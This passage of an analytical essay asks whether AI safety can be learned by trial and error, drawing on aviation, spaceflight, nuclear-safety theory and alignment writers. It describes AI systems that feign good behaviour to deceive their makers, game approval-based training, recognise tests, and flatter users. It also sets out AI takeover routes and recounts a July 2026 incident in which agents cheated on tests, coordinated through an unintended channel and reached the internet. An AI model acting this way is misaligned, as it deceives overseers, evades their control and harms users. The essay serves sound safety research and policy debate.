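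These figures come from one database, whose editors rely on what journalists find surprising and what volunteers submit, mostly in English. They are still good evidence that a public list can't replace an investigation. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state. This should produce better information than press coverage, but developers can report only the incidents they notice.

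Near misses are harder still to collect. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations using AI give their staff an easy and protected way to report them, much as NASA does for pilots. But someone who nearly acts on a model's bad advice may not realise it, whereas a pilot who nearly flies into a mountain usually does. The paper's other suggestion would partly solve this problem. Testers would plant controlled faults in realistic work and see whether people notice and recover, as Rocketdyne used bombs to test whether its engines could recover from instability.

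Finally, aviation regulators can ground a fleet. They let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after one crashed, but after a second crash they grounded the whole fleet for well over a year. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), Boeing had defended the plane's new flight-control system by citing its success in a military tanker, where it worked differently. OpenAI's pauses in 2026, by contrast, were its own decisions. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. This is technically easy for a hosted model, as OpenAI showed when it replaced its flattering update in about a day.

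A model that somebody else is running is much harder to stop. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, checking or restricting models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that large providers already have in production, but that helps little unless the company running the model cooperates. None of the 20 was adequate against a state with strong technical capabilities. Anyone who can retrain a model can remove the restrictions built into it.

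Governments could appoint independent investigators, make companies share their findings and give a regulator the power to stop a model. But no law can keep accidents small, and much of the case against Altman's analogy depends on that limit.

### Problems that nobody sees

John Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. He accepts that trial and error works well in most fields, where engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and correct it. His *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues that humanity will probably survive if this works for AI, so people worried about extinction should study the ways it can fail. Two widely known ones are a sudden jump in what AI systems can do and a system that behaves well in order to deceive its makers, but he thinks less dramatic failures are more likely.

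Suppose a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. Some will fix faults, but it is often easier to stop the program from reporting them. The dashboard shows fewer errors while customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks training a model on people's approval has the same effect, because it rewards the model both for avoiding mistakes and for making mistakes people overlook.

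OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users, is a fair example, but the company recognised the fault within days, so such faults do not always stay hidden. The argument is strongest for faults that users cannot recognise even when they look for them.

People may also look for the wrong thing. In one of Wentworth's examples, somebody asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator and gets one that works perfectly. Nobody thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb, and the plans are already online. His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but slowly poisoned people for decades, damage that no short laboratory test could have measured.

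Slow feedback mattered in the history of leaded petrol, but so did the decision to continue using it despite warnings. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, workers died making the additive in the 1920s, and public-health experts objected at the time.

The last of Wentworth's difficulties comes from Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. Trial and error can show which arguments persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because someone can count the votes, but it can't show whether he should vote for her. Similarly, a company can test whether people enjoy talking to a chatbot far more easily than whether it makes them better off.

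People can sometimes recover from a hidden problem. Countries eventually stopped using leaded petrol, although it had done immense harm by then. Wentworth replies that organisations have always hidden problems, and that humanity has survived because it was hard to cause extinction with twentieth-century technology. His argument therefore depends on how much damage a future AI system could do before anyone corrected it.

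### Failures that nobody can repair

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for more than two decades, takes his examples from space. NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to weaken. Its designers had foreseen that it might need corrections, so they had made it possible to send new software by radio. In November 1982 controllers sent an update to manage the battery better, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive a correction. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) concludes that a means of repair helps only until something breaks it. CrowdStrike's customers had a similar but less severe problem in 2024, when the faulty file disabled the computers that needed its replacement,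 because technicians could still reach those computers in person.

NASA lost contact with Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve and collected in the pipes during the eleven-month journey, then exploded when controllers prepared to use the engine. NASA had earlier probes to learn from and understood the physics and chemistry far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI model, but it could not reproduce eleven months in space on the ground.

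Yudkowsky argues that developers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone. They then have to rely on what they learned from those systems when they build one that could. A test differs from the real situation partly because it is safe. Lending somebody ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because a patient thief would repay the ten to get the chance to steal the billion.

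The space probes show that careful engineers with good theories can miss a fault that appears only in use. They are weaker evidence for the whole argument, because NASA could recover from both failures, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. In 1996 it launched Mars Global Surveyor, which carried spare copies of several of Mars Observer's instruments and worked for about ten years. NASA could learn from losing a probe because the people who had built it were safe on Earth.

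Small risks of an unrecoverable failure add up quickly. If each of 100 independent trials carries a 1 per cent risk, the chance of surviving them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, developers would have to cut the risk to about one in 950 per trial.

Nobody knows the real figure for AI, and we have no reason to expect it to stay constant. Developers may learn from each trial, which would lower the risk, but they also build more capable systems, which may raise it.

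| Risk of an unrecoverable failure in each trial | Chance of surviving 100 trials |
|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 37% |
| 1% at first, falling by a tenth after every trial | 90% |
| 0.1% throughout | 90% |
| 0.1% at first, doubling every 20 trials | 41% |

Learning at the rate in the second row helps as much as starting with a tenth of the risk. In the last row, growing capabilities cancel nearly all the benefit of a safe start. The first 20 trials would show almost no sign of this, because their combined risk is less than 3 per cent and they would almost certainly go well.

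### Does there have to be a critical try?

People who share Yudkowsky's worry often say that humanity must succeed on the "first critical try". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) that drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try too, since a person killed by poisoned water can't learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about it because poison is very unlikely. An attempt is frightening only if failure is both fatal and reasonably probable, and the phrase establishes only that failure would be fatal.

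He ties the idea to the earliest moment when AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. From then on, safety depends on what the systems choose to do, because limits on their abilities no longer protect people. He distinguishes four ways such a moment might arrive.

| How AI systems could take over | What they would have to do | How people might prevent the opportunity |
|---|---|---|
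| One system acts alone | That system tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system |
| Several systems coordinate | All of them try, and they can communicate | Depend less on AI to restrain AI, and block private channels between systems |
| Several seek power separately within a short time | Many try at about the same time, perhaps during a war | Very difficult, because they need no communication |
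| Several seek power separately over a long time | Many try, months or years apart | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

Carlsmith thinks it may be possible to prevent any AI system from becoming strong enough to take over alone, and that this is worth working for. Coordination between systems is harder to rule out, because the obvious defence against a very capable AI attacker is a very capable AI defender, and the two might join forces. The July 2026 attack makes this concern more concrete, because the agents cooperated through a channel nobody had meant to give them. They were far too weak to threaten humanity, so their developer could learn from the attack.

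There may also be several critical tries. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay expects AI systems to help build their successors, with a new chance of disaster at each generation. If two independent attempts each had a two-in-three chance of success, both would succeed only 44 per cent of the time. The same commenter says developers can make an attempt less of a first by testing very similar systems in very similar conditions, or make it less critical by adding monitoring and other layers of defence, so that a failure is survivable.

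### What weaker systems can teach

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that the critical attempt must succeed, but disagrees that researchers can learn little before it. In his reply to an earlier Yudkowsky essay, he wrote that researchers can study small examples of alignment failures, try to interpret what happens inside models, and make progress by ordinary experiment. He sees the difficulty as institutional. A rocket with a serious fault usually fails to fly, so its builders have to deal with the fault, but a company may be able to build a very capable AI system without having solved the alignment problem.

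Yudkowsky says he never denied the value of experiments, and his defenders add that the issue is whether researchers will learn enough. In the same discussion, Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, gave a fuller version of Christiano's view. He argued that every level of capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, but that work with the weaker systems available beforehand can reduce it substantially. The size of the reduction depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks thinks Yudkowsky has explained why such preparation might fail but has not addressed the best reasons to expect it to help.

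A version of this argument arose in April 2023, when Starship's first full flight ended in an explosion. Yudkowsky commented that success with superintelligence would be as hard as landing Starship safely on that first attempt. Many readers objected that SpaceX had not done everything it could to avoid failure, because losing an uncrewed rocket was acceptable. They were right, so the explosion is weak evidence of what SpaceX could have done if it had been allowed only one launch.

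One participant replied more usefully by asking what one launch would have cost. If getting it right the first time adds 10 per cent to the price of a project, people can pay it. If it doubles the price, they have a problem, and if it multiplies the price by ten, they need a difficult political decision to get the money. Another participant guessed that cutting the chance of failure from 10 per cent to 1 per cent might by itself take ten times the budget and time, but nobody offered data for either view.

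The Saturn V's first flight, in November 1967, succeeded with all three stages working, after thousands of engine tests on the ground. Carlsmith cites the Moon landing as a complex task that people got right on the first try by working first in similar conditions where less was at stake. But NASA had flown a rehearsal to within about ten miles of the Moon's surface two months before the landing, and three astronauts had died in a fire during a ground test in 1967. The programme could survive its failures and learn from them. NASA also knew fairly well how its rehearsals differed from the landing, and AI developers often lack that knowledge about their own tests.

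In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), the AI researcher and novelist Max Harms asks what it would take for trial and error to succeed with AI. He imagines a system about as capable as a large team of very clever people. Its makers have trained it to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and lets them shut it down, and they control how many copies run and how fast. They can read its reasoning. Specialists examine its internal workings, and testers tempt it to misbehave when it thinks nobody is watching. The person in charge is wise and cautious, and Harms leaves out competition with rivals. These conditions are much better than any company now has.

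Even then, Harms thinks the attempt would be reckless and would probably fail, but he does not think anyone can know this in advance. He puts the chance of disaster at 25 per cent from a jump in capabilities, 50 per cent from deception and hidden problems, and 70 per cent from confusion about what corrigibility is. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent. He presents the numbers as thinking aloud, and the result depends heavily on them. If each danger had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of avoiding all three would be about 73 per cent.

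Wentworth replied that the imagined training would reward a system for looking corrigible, which may be much easier than being corrigible. Harms compared this to teaching algebra. A teacher can't see understanding directly, but a pupil who passes harder and harder tests without hints has probably learned some algebra. Wentworth answered that people who use one thing to measure another are often badly wrong about how the two are related. In OpenAI's experiment with Apollo Research, covert behaviour became much rarer, but this may be partly because the models recognised the tests, so the result is consistent with both positions.

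Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of what this dispute assumes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, because organisations need years to adapt their work to a new technology and are especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. They expect this to leave time to notice failures and respond. They favour building resilience through many separate defences that limit harm and help people recover, and they doubt that the important safeguards lie inside the model.

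Slow adoption protects well against faults that appear when customers use a system, but less well against harm from a developer's own tests, which is where the July attack began. Hugging Face did, however, show some of the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend when it detected the attack, limited it and repaired the damage. Their case becomes much weaker if a future system can do great harm before many people have adopted it, which they think is unlikely.

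The disagreement is largely about whether the failures of weaker systems predict those of stronger ones, and whether developers would notice the signs in time. The evidence on prediction is mixed. Researchers had watched models cheat on tests for years before the July attack, so its motive was familiar, but the size of the group, the way the agents pooled their discoveries and the newer model's persistence were much less familiar. Developers could test their foresight by publishing what they expect to go wrong with each new model before they train it, then counting the serious failures they did not predict.

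OpenAI took 54 days to raise the decisive alarm in 2026. If a developer trains a more capable model every four months, a delay that long uses up nearly half the time it has to apply the lesson. The developer partly controls both the delay and the interval between models, so its ability to learn from failure depends on how it is organised as well as on the technology.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

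Perrow, the sociologist who disagreed with Vaughan about Challenger, thought that some systems would have serious accidents however well people ran them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that a system is dangerous when its parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee and one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. He called the resulting accidents "normal", even if they are rare, because they come from the structure of the system. Safety devices can make matters worse by adding more parts to interact. He recommended giving up technologies that could cause catastrophic harm and had safer alternatives, and he believed nuclear power was one of them.

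A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts was struck by how few disasters occurred on aircraft carriers and in air traffic control, both of which looked very dangerous on Perrow's account. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe drew five principles from studies of such high-reliability organisations: staff think constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations, pay attention to day-to-day operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and let whoever knows most about a problem make the decision, whatever that person's rank.

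In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to compare the theories. He had expected the record to support the optimists, since there had been no accidental nuclear explosion, but he found so many near misses that he thought Perrow's theory explained it better. The optimists can answer that every near miss ended safely. The dispute has been hard to settle because both sides can cite the same incidents as evidence.

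Writers on AI now draw on both traditions. Kroll and colleagues follow Perrow in holding that a complex system can fail even when every part works as designed. They object to judging safety by a model's test scores, because the model is only one part of the system. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) borrows a related point from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Greater accuracy can make facial recognition more harmful, for example. Airlines fly safely with imperfect weather forecasts because pilots and controllers allow for the errors.

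In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's account of Challenger to AI companies, and also draw on Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX. They argue that a company can follow all its safety procedures correctly and still be heading for a catastrophe. The way OpenAI resumed testing in early July 2026 fits their description uncomfortably well. But their argument is better as a warning than as a forecast, because three cases chosen for ending in disaster cannot show how often organisations with the same habits avoid one.

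The optimistic theory appeals to people who want to improve the companies from within. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses it to argue that extreme rigour can prevent disasters, and proposes adding public audits and outside critics. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies the theory more loosely. Its program runs a task several times and accepts the consensus, which the paper presents as an example of deferring to expertise. Weick and Sutcliffe meant almost the opposite, that one person who understands the problem should be able to overrule everyone else. Several runs of similar models are also likely to make some of the same mistakes, as the 27 versions of Knight and Leveson's program did.

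Kroll and colleagues think organisations can learn useful habits from reliable ones, but they warn against treating a "safety culture" as something that can be adopted ready-made. Appointing an official critic achieves little if colleagues regard the objections as a formality. It matters more whether the organisation has agreed beforehand that a certain kind of objection will stop the work. Thiokol's engineers were free to object in 1986, but they lost the argument. In 2025 OpenAI decided that bad model behaviour could block a launch, which is a step towards such an agreement, although the company still decides when that rule applies.

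The July attack partly supports both theories. As Perrow would have predicted, agents, test software and network services interacted in ways their designers had not expected. But staff had noticed both the messages and the internet access in May, and an organisation with the habits Weick and Sutcliffe describe would have had a good chance of stopping the tests then. Their more optimistic theory therefore explains this incident better than Perrow's. Good habits might still not be enough with a system that could hide the signs.

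AI companies also lack much of what made the reliable organisations reliable. A carrier's crew lands similar aircraft on the same deck thousands of times, and everybody aboard knows what a crash would look like. AI developers replace their models every few months, under pressure from competitors. La Porte and his colleagues stressed that the organisations they studied had to learn about their worst failures without having them. The crews were able to learn from drills, small errors and other people's accidents because they already knew which failures they had to prevent.
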